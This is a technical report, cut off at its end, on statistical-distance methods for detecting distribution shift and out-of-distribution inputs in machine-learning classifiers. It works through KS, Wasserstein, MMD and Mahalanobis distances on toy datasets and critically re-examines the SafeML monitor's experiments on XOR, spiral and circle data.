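# Synthetic toy datasets for evaluating statistical-distance safety methods

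## What are statistical-distance safety methods, and why test them on toy data?

Statistical-distance safety methods help an operator decide whether to trust a machine-learning model on new data by measuring how far those data lie from the model's training data. A statistical distance measures how different two distributions are, or how far one input lies from a distribution. The larger the distance, the more reason the operator has to doubt the model's output. Researchers often try such a method first on a toy dataset, which is a small dataset drawn from a distribution that its creator specified, such as points along two spirals or in the four quarters of a square.

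An example from aerial photography shows why such a method would be useful. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained image classifiers to recognise types of scene from above, with search-and-rescue drones in mind. One classifier, a standard network called ResNet-18, correctly labelled 98.2% of held-out photographs from the collection it was trained on, but only 84.4% of photographs from a second collection that other researchers had put together independently. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

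Almansour and Tonguz could measure the loss because both collections came with correct labels. A drone in the air has only the photographs, and *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that nobody can compute the error on new data directly without labels. In medicine, the labels may not exist yet. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so it can take up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right.

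The distance is used in place of the missing accuracy. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that keeps driving while its camera data stay statistically close to the training data and asks the driver to take over when they do not. Using distance this way assumes that error rises with it, but Nguyen and colleagues stress that only some shifts make a model worse. An operator who gets an alarm for every harmless change will soon start ignoring the alarms.

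### Shift monitors and OOD detectors

Statistical-distance safety methods cover two different tasks that writers often confuse. A shift monitor compares a batch of new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ. Formally, it has one sample from a distribution P and another from a distribution Q, and must judge whether P = Q. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector takes a single input x, gives it a score S(x) for how unfamiliar it is, and calls it OOD if S(x) is greater than a threshold λ. Inputs that come from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD, though with real photographs people can disagree about whether an input is ID or OOD.

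Tests on batches and tests on single inputs cannot replace each other. A hundred beach photographs in a row are an unusual batch for a classifier trained on dozens of types of scene, even though each photograph is ordinary. A single corrupted image in a batch of a thousand hardly changes the batch's distribution. Rabanser and colleagues say that their monitors cannot classify a given input as in or out of distribution, and that with only one new input the problem becomes anomaly detection, which has its own literature.

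Almansour and Tonguz ran both kinds of method on the aerial photographs. The monitors processed batches of 16, 32 or 64 images and generally detected the shift more often as the batch grew, though one did well even at 16. The six detectors assessed each photograph immediately but separated the two collections only moderately. A monitor has to wait for its batch to fill, and a fast-moving drone may not have the time.

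### Distances between two samples of one feature

The oldest distances compare two lists of numbers, such as the values of one input feature in training and in use. They all start from the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives, for each value x, the share of a sample that lies at or below x. The documentation of SafeML, the software that grew out of the work by Aslansefat and colleagues, gives a small example in which the trusted sample is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and the observed sample is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45. If F is the ECDF of the trusted sample and G is that of the observed sample, then F(0.2) = 0.5, because two of the four trusted values lie at or below 0.2. G(0.2) = 0.25, so the gap at that point is 0.25.

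The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

In the example the gap is 0.25 just after each trusted value and closes again at the next observed one, so KS = 0.25.

The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other:

Kuiper = max (F(x) − G(x)) + max (G(x) − F(x))

Here F never falls below G, so the second term is zero and Kuiper is also 0.25. The two statistics differ when the spread of a sample changes. Suppose the observed values were 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, and 0.28, with the same mean as the trusted sample but closer together. F would then be up to 0.5 above G on the left and up to 0.5 below it on the right, so KS = 0.5 and Kuiper = 1.

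Both of these look only at extremes. The Cramér-von Mises distance uses every point of the pooled sample and adds up the squared gaps:

CvM = Σ (F(x) − G(x))²

The shifted sample has four gaps of 0.25, and their squares sum to 0.25. Many programs multiply this sum by a constant that depends on the sample sizes. *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, which would give 1 for the same example. Because of these differences, a published value is hard to interpret without its formula.

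The Anderson-Darling distance is the same sum with a weight. With H for the ECDF of the two samples pooled,

AD = Σ (F(x) − G(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))]

leaving out the last point, where the divisor is zero. The reason for the weight is that chance alone makes ECDFs wobble most in the middle of the data and least at the ends, so a gap of a given size is better evidence near the ends. In the example the two outer gaps contribute 0.57 each and the two inner ones 0.27 each, for a total of 1.68. In *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test with Distribution Function Constraints* (2016) the two distances appear as members of one family that differ only in this weight.

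The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

In one dimension, when the samples have equal size, an easier way to compute W is to pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, then average the differences. In the example, every observed value is 0.05 above its partner, so W = 0.05. Unlike the other four distances, W depends on how far apart the values are, in the feature's own units. If the observed sample drifted to 10 or 1,000, KS would stay at 1 once the samples no longer overlapped, while W would keep growing.

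| Distance | Shifted sample (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45) | Squeezed sample (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Kuiper | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Anderson-Darling | 1.68 | 4.34 |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The squeezed sample is further from the trusted one by all five distances, but how much further depends on the distance used. The ratio is four for Kuiper and 1.6 for Wasserstein.

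### Distances between whole inputs

The ECDF is harder to use on real inputs because they have many features. In one dimension, the largest gap always occurs at a data point, so a program need check only n places. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2026) explains that in d dimensions the largest gap can occur at any combination of the data's coordinates, and there are n to the power of d of those. A hundred points with ten features already give 10²⁰ candidates. Shortcuts exist, but according to *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015), the KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests have remained mainly one-dimensional tools. A monitor that uses them usually compares marginal distributions (the distribution of each feature taken by itself) and ignores how the features vary together.

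Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel, a function k that turns two points into a similarity, commonly the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how quickly. The squared distance between a sample of x's and a sample of y's is then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

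where each average runs over all pairs. Put in words, it is the similarity within each sample minus twice the similarity across them. With a suitable kernel, which statisticians call characteristic, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are the same, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, set out.

Four points are enough to show that MMD can detect a difference that feature-by-feature ECDF distances miss. Suppose one sample is (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other is (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature takes the values 0 and 1 once in each sample, so every ECDF distance, applied feature by feature, is zero. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 across them, and MMD² is 0.40.

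OOD detectors need a distance from one input to a body of training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input x lies from the training mean μ, scaled by the covariance Σ of the training data, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have mean 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at Euclidean distance 4 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4, because a value of 4 is much more unusual for the feature that varies less.

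The nearest-neighbour distance dispenses with the mean. It is the distance from x to the k-th closest training point z:

r(x) = ‖x − z₍ₖ₎‖

Take training values −5, −4, 4 and 5, and a new input at 0. With k = 1, the new input's nearest-neighbour distance is 4, while each training point is only 1 away from its own nearest neighbour. The Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible score, because the new input equals the training mean, even though no training value is close to it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed the nearest-neighbour score for this sort of reason in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance commonly treat each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, but when Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on a trained image network, the data did not fit it.

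For images, the features are rarely pixels. Sun and colleagues, like Almansour and Tonguz, measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before it assigns a class. A ResNet-18 embedding contains 512 numbers per image. Distances between embeddings cannot recover information that the network has discarded by that stage.

### From a distance to an alarm

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so a monitor has to know how large a distance chance alone would produce. The usual way to find out is a permutation test, which works with any of the distances between samples. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, lay out the procedure in four steps:

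1. Compute the distance between the training sample and the new sample.
2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, deal them out into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between the groups.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the value that only a chosen share of the shuffled distances exceed, commonly 5%.
4. Raise the alarm if the original distance exceeds that value.

If both samples came from the same distribution, the assignment of points to samples is arbitrary, so the shuffled distances are as likely as the original one. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original.

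The eight points in the SafeML example can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. The KS distance of 0.25 is the smallest that any of these divisions can give, because the lowest point always creates a gap of that size, so the p-value is 1. By construction, every observed value has moved up by 0.05, but the test does not detect the shift. With four points per sample, the KS test can detect a difference at the 5% level only if the samples do not overlap, which happens in two of the 70 divisions.

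Testing each feature separately also makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor runs 32 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 81%. Rabanser and colleagues, who reduced their images to 32 numbers, used the Bonferroni correction. They divided the 5% by the number of tests and raised an alarm only if some feature's p-value fell below the result, about 0.0016. This correction makes a modest change in one feature harder to detect.

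Two rates describe how good a monitor is. Test power is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none. To estimate power, a researcher picks two distributions that differ, draws a sample from each, runs the test, repeats this many times and calculates the share of runs that raise an alarm. Doing the same with two samples from one distribution estimates the false alarm rate. Both rates are needed because a monitor that raises an alarm on every batch has perfect power but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, advise comparing the power of tests only where their false alarm rates are acceptable.

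A test's power also depends on how the two samples differ. With 50 points per sample, Dowd found that KS and Kuiper were less powerful than the other ECDF distances when the mean shifted, but Kuiper was among the better ones when the spread increased. In Rolke's much larger set of simulations, on data with several features, MMD was the best single choice for comparing two continuous samples, but no method was reliable in every case.

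The standard measure for OOD detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as less familiar than a random ID input. Suppose higher scores mean less familiar inputs, three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5. The six detectors on the aerial photographs scored between 0.71 and 0.77, with Mahalanobis the highest.

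A detector in use needs a threshold, although AUROC can be computed without one. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the reference data alone. It sorts the nearest-neighbour distances of n reference points in ascending order and takes the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the accepted false alarm rate. With 1,000 points and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance. Sun and colleagues similarly set theirs so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and they report the share of OOD inputs that also pass, known as FPR95, where lower is better.

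### What toy data offer

The results of Sun and colleagues also show how hard it can be to learn from real data. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used five other image collections as OOD inputs. On average, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 29% of the OOD images and the Mahalanobis detector missed 38%. But the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five collections. Its average was worse because it did much worse on the other two, one of which was a collection of pictures of places, where it missed 84% of the images and the nearest-neighbour detector missed 48%. Some property of the images changes which detector does better, but we can't tell from the table which property it is. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge a similar difficulty. Their collections differ in several respects at once, so they can't attribute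 the results to any particular shift.

Researchers who build a toy dataset decide what differs between its distributions, so they can include exactly the shift they want to study, a practice described in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). For example, they can move the mean by half a standard deviation, then by a whole one, while keeping everything else fixed.

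With toy data, the evaluator also knows the truth, including whether a shift occurred. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) counts this as a key strength of simulated data in general. It matters a good deal for a safety monitor, because counting false alarms requires knowing that no shift had occurred when the alarm was raised. A 2018 essay, *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility*, makes a related point about new statistical methods in biology, which is that on real data nobody knows how many of the findings are true.

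Toy samples take almost no computation to generate, so evaluators can draw enough of them to measure a method's performance precisely. An estimate of 80% power from 100 simulated batches has a standard error of four percentage points. With 10,000 independent batches, which few hospitals could supply from their patients, the standard error falls to 0.4 percentage points.

Finally, two-dimensional data can be plotted and inspected by eye. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) built a software package around this advantage, arguing that it is hard to see what a detector is doing on complicated data. Their plots colour the whole plane by the detector's confidence, so a region the detector wrongly treats as familiar appears in the wrong shade.

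A handful of shapes recur:

- XOR data fill a square whose diagonally opposite quarters share a class, so that neither coordinate alone gives the class away.
- Spiral data form two arms that wind around each other, one for each class.
- Circle data put one class inside a disc and the other around it, though in some versions, including the one in phepy, the points lie along a closed curve with nothing inside.
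- Two moons are two half-circles of points, each with one tip in the hollow of the other.
- Gaussian clusters are bell-shaped clouds around chosen centres; in the Blob data of Liu and colleagues, two distributions share the same nine centres and differ only in the shape of the clouds.

Many of these toy datasets are older than the methods researchers now test on them. *SafeML*, by Sorokos, Aslansefat and colleagues, lists the XOR, spiral and circle data as coming from mlbench, a library for the statistical language R.

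The control that makes toy data informative also makes it easy to bias the results. Siepe and colleagues liken a simulation to a controlled experiment and a test on a real dataset to a case study, but they warn that simulations leave researchers unusually free to pick the conditions, change them easily, and choose which results to report. According to the 2018 essay, many investigators simulate data from exactly the distributions their own method assumes, and the method then does well. A Mahalanobis detector has this advantage when its developer tests it on a single Gaussian cloud. Even a fairly designed simulation provides only preliminary evidence. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* compares simulations to test-tube and animal studies, which medicine relies on without treating them as proof that a drug works in patients. Similarly, a shift monitor that catches every change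 in a pair of spirals may not do as well on the photographs, patients or roads it will meet in use.

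## What did the SafeML monitor show on XOR, spiral and circle data?

SafeML is a shift monitor that estimates a classifier's accuracy from the distance between its training data and new data. Aslansefat and colleagues released it as a preprint in May 2020 and published it in a conference volume that September. They first tested it on XOR, spiral and circle data, and a reader can check much of the results by hand because they are small. Other researchers have since built on SafeML. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists extensions to time series and regression, and applications to intrusion detection and offshore wind turbine inspection. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

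### How the monitor works

The developer trains a classifier on a dataset with trustworthy labels and measures the classifier's accuracy. For each feature in each class, the monitor stores the ECDF of the training values. All three toy datasets have two classes and two features, so the monitor stores four ECDFs for each dataset.

Once the classifier is in use, the monitor collects new inputs in a buffer until it has enough, and groups them by the class the classifier predicts. Aslansefat and colleagues call these predicted classes "untrusted labels". The monitor then computes the distance between each group and the stored curves for the same class. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's decisions. If it is slightly too large, the system gathers more inputs and measures again. If it is much too large, the system calls a human or switches to another fallback.

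The 2020 paper does not specify how many inputs are enough or how large a distance is too large. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues explain that a small buffer of inputs gives the test little power, a low threshold causes many false alarms, and a high threshold misses dangerous conditions. They set the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Their initial threshold is the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, and the project's overview of SafeML leaves the buffer size and threshold to experts in each application.

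Because the monitor groups inputs by predicted class, the distance grows both when the inputs have changed and when the classifier puts inputs in the wrong group. When no shift has occurred, only misclassification and chance can produce a distance.

### From an error bound to a distance

Aslansefat and colleagues justify the method with a derivation that starts from ordinary classification between two classes. For an input x, the best possible classifier picks the more probable class, so its chance of being wrong is the probability of the other one:

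P(error | x) = min [P(class 1 | x), P(class 2 | x)]

A minimum is awkward to integrate. For any two non-negative numbers a and b, however, min [a, b] is never more than a^λ b^(1−λ), where λ is any number from 0 to 1. Putting this in place of the minimum and adding up over all x gives the Chernoff bound:

P(error) ≤ P₁^λ P₂^(1−λ) ∫ p₁(x)^λ p₂(x)^(1−λ) dx

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two classes, and p₁ and p₂ are their probability densities. The integral measures overlap. It is 1 if the two densities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all. For Gaussian classes it equals e^(−θ), where θ depends only on the means and covariances, and with λ = ½, which the paper adopts for simplicity, θ is known as the Bhattacharyya distance. One minus the bound then serves as the probability of a correct decision:

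P(correct) = 1 − √(P₁P₂) e^(−θ)

The formulas so far describe how well a classifier can tell two classes apart, but the monitor has to compare a class in training with the same class in use. According to the paper, comparing a class with itself should make P(error) equal to one and P(correct) equal to zero, but with equal shares and θ = 0, the formula gives 0.5 for both. P(correct) also moves in the wrong direction for a monitor. It is at its lowest possible value when the data match the training data exactly, and it rises towards 1 as the data drift away.

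The next step replaces densities with cumulative distribution functions, so that ECDF distances can come in. Suppose the classifier cuts a single feature at a threshold T and assigns everything below T to class 2 and everything above it to class 1. It makes a mistake on the part of class 1 below T and the part of class 2 above T. The paper adds these up:

P(error) = F₁(T) + 1 − F₂(T) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T))

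This sum leaves out a factor of one half. If the classes are equally common, each contributes only half of the inputs, so the right-hand side should be ½ [1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T))]. The slip does not change the direction of the relationship, in which a wide gap between the classes means a low error. But the formula that follows, and on which the monitor relies, is

P(error) ≈ max (F₂(x) − F₁(x))

so the error has gone from one minus the gap to the gap itself. A simple case shows that both cannot hold for the same pair of distributions. Let class 2 be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and class 1 between 2 and 3. A threshold at 1.5 separates them perfectly. The gap there is 1, so the first formula gives an error of 0, which is correct, and the second gives an error of 1. If the two classes were identical, the first formula would give 1 and the second 0, while the true error would be 0.5.

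The second formula is reasonable if F₁ and F₂ represent the same class in training and in use. A wide gap is then a bad sign, because the classifier is working on inputs unlike those it learned from. But this is a new assumption that the threshold formula does not imply. The number of errors a given gap causes depends on the position of the classifier's boundary, which no longer appears in the formula.

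There is one thing that can be proved about the same-class comparison when no shift has occurred. Suppose that a share e of the inputs that the classifier assigns to class A really belong to class B, and that the classifier also misses a share e of the real members of A. The correctly recognised members of A then make up 1 − e of both the predicted group and the real class. Two distributions with that much in common cannot have ECDFs that differ by more than e at any point, so KS ≤ e. If errors fall evenly on the two classes, 1 − e is the classifier's accuracy, and therefore

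1 − KS ≥ accuracy

1 − KS is an upper bound on accuracy, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it is close to the true value. Apart from chance, any error in a monitor that uses it as an estimate will be an overestimate of the classifier's accuracy. The paper remarks that overestimating the classifier's error would raise no safety concern, which is true, but overestimating accuracy means underestimating that error.

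### The experiment on XOR data

Each toy dataset had two features and two classes. Aslansefat and colleagues used 80% of the points for training and testing and kept 20% for validation. They measured true accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the other nine tenths. They report both the average and the minimum accuracy over the ten folds, but give the minimum more weight because safety depends on the worst case. The minimum is a less stable target than the average, however, because it tends to fall as the number of folds rises, even for the same classifier.

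They compared five classifiers:

- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) separates the classes with a straight line.
- A classification tree (CART) asks a series of yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time.
- A random forest (RF) takes a vote among many such trees.
- The k-nearest-neighbours method (KNN) assigns the majority class among the closest training points.
- A support vector machine (SVM) can draw a curved boundary.

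The paper groups CART with LDA as a linear method, but only LDA is limited to a single straight boundary. A decision tree's boundary can have corners, and CART classified more than 99% of XOR points correctly on average.

The first five columns of figures in the table below are the accuracies estimated from the distances on XOR, and the last two are the true accuracies. The fifth distance combines Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling.

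| Classifier | KS | Kuiper | Anderson-Darling | Wasserstein | Combined | True minimum | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.903 | 0.755 | 0.986 | 0.508 | 0.591 |
| CART | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| KNN | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
| SVM | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| RF | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

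All five distances correctly ranked LDA last. A monitor with a well-chosen threshold could have rejected it and kept the other four, but the threshold would have to suit the distance. If an operator required an estimated accuracy of at least 0.95, a monitor using the Anderson-Darling distance would reject only LDA. With KS, it would reject all five classifiers, including a random forest whose accuracy never fell below 99.5%. With the combined distance, it would accept all five, including LDA, which was wrong almost half the time in its worst fold.

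The estimates for LDA are also far too high. The Wasserstein distance comes closest of the five measures, but it still overstates LDA's minimum accuracy by 25 percentage points. KS overstates it by 26 points and Anderson-Darling by 39.

The KS estimates for the four accurate classifiers differ by only 0.003, and they wrongly place the random forest and the tree, the two most accurate, below KNN and the SVM. None of the five distances ranks the random forest first. Farhad and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as showing that accuracy falls as distance rises. On XOR, this holds across the five classifiers only because LDA is so much worse than the others.

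Sampling error probably explains why the four KS estimates are near 0.93 when the true accuracies are higher. The published accuracies are multiples of about 1/240, so a fold must have held about 240 points and the whole dataset about 3,000. If the monitor compared roughly 300 validation points of each class with 1,200 training points, the KS distance would average about 0.06 even when both samples came from the same distribution, and a perfect classifier would get an estimate of about 0.94. If all four classifiers labelled the same validation points, they would share most of this error and their estimates would be close together, as they are in the table.

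The sixth measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, did much worse. Its estimate was 0.155 for LDA and about 0.497 for each of the other classifiers. The formula for P(correct) can't produce a value below 0.5, so these figures seem to be something else, possibly the error bound √(P₁P₂) e^(−θ), which is 0.5 for two matching distributions and falls as they separate.

HyperAI's *Classification On Xor*, an online leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, cites the SafeML paper and lists 77.2% for LDA and 92.8% for CART. These figures are the monitor's estimates from the KS column, but the leaderboard presents them as the classifiers' real accuracies. It also lists the SVM's estimate under KNN.

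### The XOR case worked by hand

The LDA result can be explained by hand. According to the documentation of *mlbench.xor* (2024), the R function that generates the data, the points are spread uniformly over the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Here, class A contains the points whose two coordinates have the same sign, and class B contains the rest.

In the XOR data, half of class A lies in the top right quarter, with x between 0 and 1, and half in the bottom left, with x between −1 and 0. The x values of class A are therefore uniform from −1 to 1, and so are its y values. The same is true of class B, so each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both classes.

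Now let the classifier cut the square with a vertical line through the centre and assign the right half to class A. Half of the points on the right belong to A and half to B, and the left side is no better, so the accuracy is 0.5. The monitor compares the stored curves for class A with the points in the right half:

- The stored x values run uniformly from −1 to 1, and the predicted group's from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the stored ECDF has reached 0.5 and the other is still at 0, so KS = 0.5.
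- The y values run uniformly from −1 to 1 in both, so KS = 0.

The average over the two features is 0.25, and the monitor estimates the classifier's accuracy at 0.75, even though the classifier performs no better than chance.

Tilting the line does not change this average. Suppose the classifier assigns a point to class A when cx + y > 0, with c between 0 and 1. Among the points on that side of the line, x has density (1 + cx)/2, compared with ½ for the whole class. The largest gap between the cumulative curves for x is c/4, at x = 0. For y, the largest gap is ½ − c/4. The two gaps add up to ½, so their average is 0.25 at any angle, and by symmetry the accuracy stays at 0.5.

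The calculation also comes close to the published figures of 0.772 for KS and 0.755 for Wasserstein. By the same method, the average Wasserstein distance is 0.25 for a vertical or horizontal cut and 0.33 for a diagonal one, which gives estimates between 0.67 and 0.75. LDA's true accuracy averaged 0.591, above 0.5, so its line can't always have passed through the centre. A line that cuts off the corner where x + y > 1 gets 62.5% of the points right if the classifier assigns that corner to class A and everything else to class B.

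Averaging the distances over the features is an assumption, because the 2020 paper gives no rule for combining them. The ECDF distance functions in SafeML's *Python API reference* each compare two one-dimensional samples, which leaves open how to merge the results across features. If the monitor took the largest distance instead of the average, a vertical cut would give the correct estimate of 0.5, while a diagonal cut would still give 0.75. The two XOR classes have the same mean, so the angle of LDA's line depends on chance variation in the sample, and the quality of the estimate under this rule would too.

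Aslansefat and colleagues tested distances that compare one feature at a time on XOR data, where neither feature alone carries information about the class. Half of the points in the predicted group belonged to the other class. The distances detected part of this error only because the classifier's straight boundary changed the marginal distributions. A classifier that swapped the two classes would be wrong on every point, yet each predicted group would have exactly the marginal distributions of the class it was supposed to match, so KS would be 0 on both features and the estimated accuracy would be 1.

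A year later, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem: the first version of SafeML did not check whether the classifier was accurate enough, and a poor classifier could make the method less precise. The second version requires the developer to reach a satisfactory accuracy before continuing. The example given is more than 95%, which would have excluded LDA from the XOR test.

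The second version also computes a p-value for each distance by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) and discards distances that chance could explain. With 300 points against 1,200, a KS distance has to exceed about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level. The four accurate classifiers had distances of about 0.07, which would be discarded. This is correct when no shift has occurred, but it means that the differences between those four estimates carried no information about the classifiers.

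### Spiral and circle data

For the other two shapes, the paper reports only the absolute difference between each estimate and the minimum true accuracy. The table below averages these differences over the five classifiers; lower is better.

| Distance | XOR | Spiral | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.096 | **0.055** | 0.094 |
| Kuiper | 0.107 | 0.064 | **0.077** |
| Anderson-Darling | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.131 |
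| Wasserstein | **0.077** | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Combined | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.461 | 0.374 | 0.432 |

The best distance is different for each shape, and it also depends on which classifiers are included. Without LDA, Anderson-Darling would be the best on XOR, with an average error of 0.009, and Wasserstein would be the best on both spiral and circle data, at about 0.03. Aslansefat and colleagues themselves single out Anderson-Darling, Wasserstein and the combined distance on XOR, and KS and Kuiper on the spiral.

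The paper's conclusion, which also covers experiments on network traffic, names KS as the most effective distance overall. The toy data support this only by a very small margin. Over all 15 pairs of shape and classifier, the average error is 0.0817 for KS, 0.0822 for Wasserstein and 0.0828 for Kuiper. The paper gives a single figure for each pair and no measure of spread. Repeating the experiment on fresh samples would have shown whether a lead of less than a tenth of a percentage point holds up. The combined distance and Bhattacharyya trail by larger margins, which are less likely to be due to chance.

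Absolute errors also don't show whether the monitor overestimated or underestimated accuracy, which is what an operator most needs to know. For LDA on the circle data, the KS estimate was off by 0.33. That could mean that the monitor rated a classifier with 50% accuracy at 83%, or that it rated one with 90% accuracy at 57%. In the first case a car would keep driving when it should not, and in the second it would hand over to the driver unnecessarily. The ceiling derived above makes an overestimate more likely, since chance would lower a KS estimate by only a few points in samples of this size. But that argument assumes that errors fall evenly on the two classes, and LDA's errors may not have done so.

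The monitor's estimates had the largest error for LDA, the classifier that most needed monitoring, on all three shapes and with every ECDF distance. On the circle data, CART had the next largest errors, 0.17 with Anderson-Darling and 0.24 with the combined distance, compared with less than 0.03 for KNN, the SVM and the random forest.

### Estimating accuracy without a shift

Every point in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training data. Aslansefat and colleagues generated a dataset, set part of it aside and compared that part with the rest. They did not move, stretch or rotate the shapes between training and use, so there was no shift for the monitor to detect. They also held out a random part of each day's data in the network-traffic experiments.

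The toy results therefore address a narrower question: whether a distance can reveal how accurate a classifier is on familiar data. Cross-validation is an easier way to find that out, and it had already measured the accuracy of all five classifiers. On XOR, the average accuracy over the ten folds differed from the minimum by 0.023, averaged over the classifiers, while the best distance was off by 0.077. The comparison slightly favors cross-validation because the average and the minimum come from the same ten folds. Still, a distance can only be useful on data from a changed distribution, where cross-validation is no longer a guide to accuracy.

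Nor did the experiments measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm, since the paper set no threshold that could trigger one.

The project's current documentation sets a higher standard than the original experiment met. SafeML's *Python quick start* warns that a distance "is not a calibrated probability of failure", although the 2020 derivation treated it much like one. SafeML's *Tutorial* tells users to test buffer sizes and thresholds on both normal and shifted data, and calls even this an experiment that does not establish safety by itself.

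Such an experiment would be easy to run on XOR data. A researcher could train a classifier on the original square, then shift the square sideways in steps of a tenth of its width, keeping the labeling rule fixed in place, and record the true and estimated accuracy after each step. Batches from the unshifted square would give the false alarm rate.

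## When does a distance fail to track a classifier's errors?

SafeML's toy experiments left open whether a distance follows a classifier's accuracy when the data change. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), drift in the input features correlates only weakly with lost performance, yet practitioners use it as a proxy.

Three toy examples help explain why a distance can fail to track a classifier's errors. The examples are original to this report, and their numbers come from formulas rather than simulations.

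### A harmful shift that feature-by-feature distances miss

Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution. They are uncorrelated in training, but in use their correlation falls to −0.9, so a high value of one usually comes with a low value of the other. The classifier is right 95% of the time when the features have the same sign and 60% of the time when their signs differ.

For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the probability of matching signs is

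P(same sign) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 0.5 when ρ = 0 and 0.144 when ρ = −0.9. The classifier's accuracy before and after the shift is therefore

before: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

after: 0.144 × 95% + 0.856 × 60% = 65.0%

Each feature on its own still has a standard normal distribution. As the samples grow, its ECDFs in training and in use converge, so every ECDF distance computed feature by feature goes to zero. In small samples the distances are above zero only by chance, so a test would raise an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate.

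MMD compares whole inputs and can detect the change. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the average similarity of two random points is 0.2000 in training, 0.2882 in use and 0.2144 across the two, so

MMD² = 0.2000 + 0.2882 − 2 × 0.2144 = 0.059

With 100 points in each sample, chance variation in MMD² has a standard deviation of about 0.007, and a permutation test would rarely miss the change.

Grouping inputs by predicted class, as SafeML does, can also help. If the classifier assigned every input with a positive first feature to class A, the share of that group with a negative second feature would rise from 50% to 86%, so the KS distance for the second feature would be at least 0.36. The size of the benefit depends on where the classifier's boundary lies.

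### A change in the labels alone

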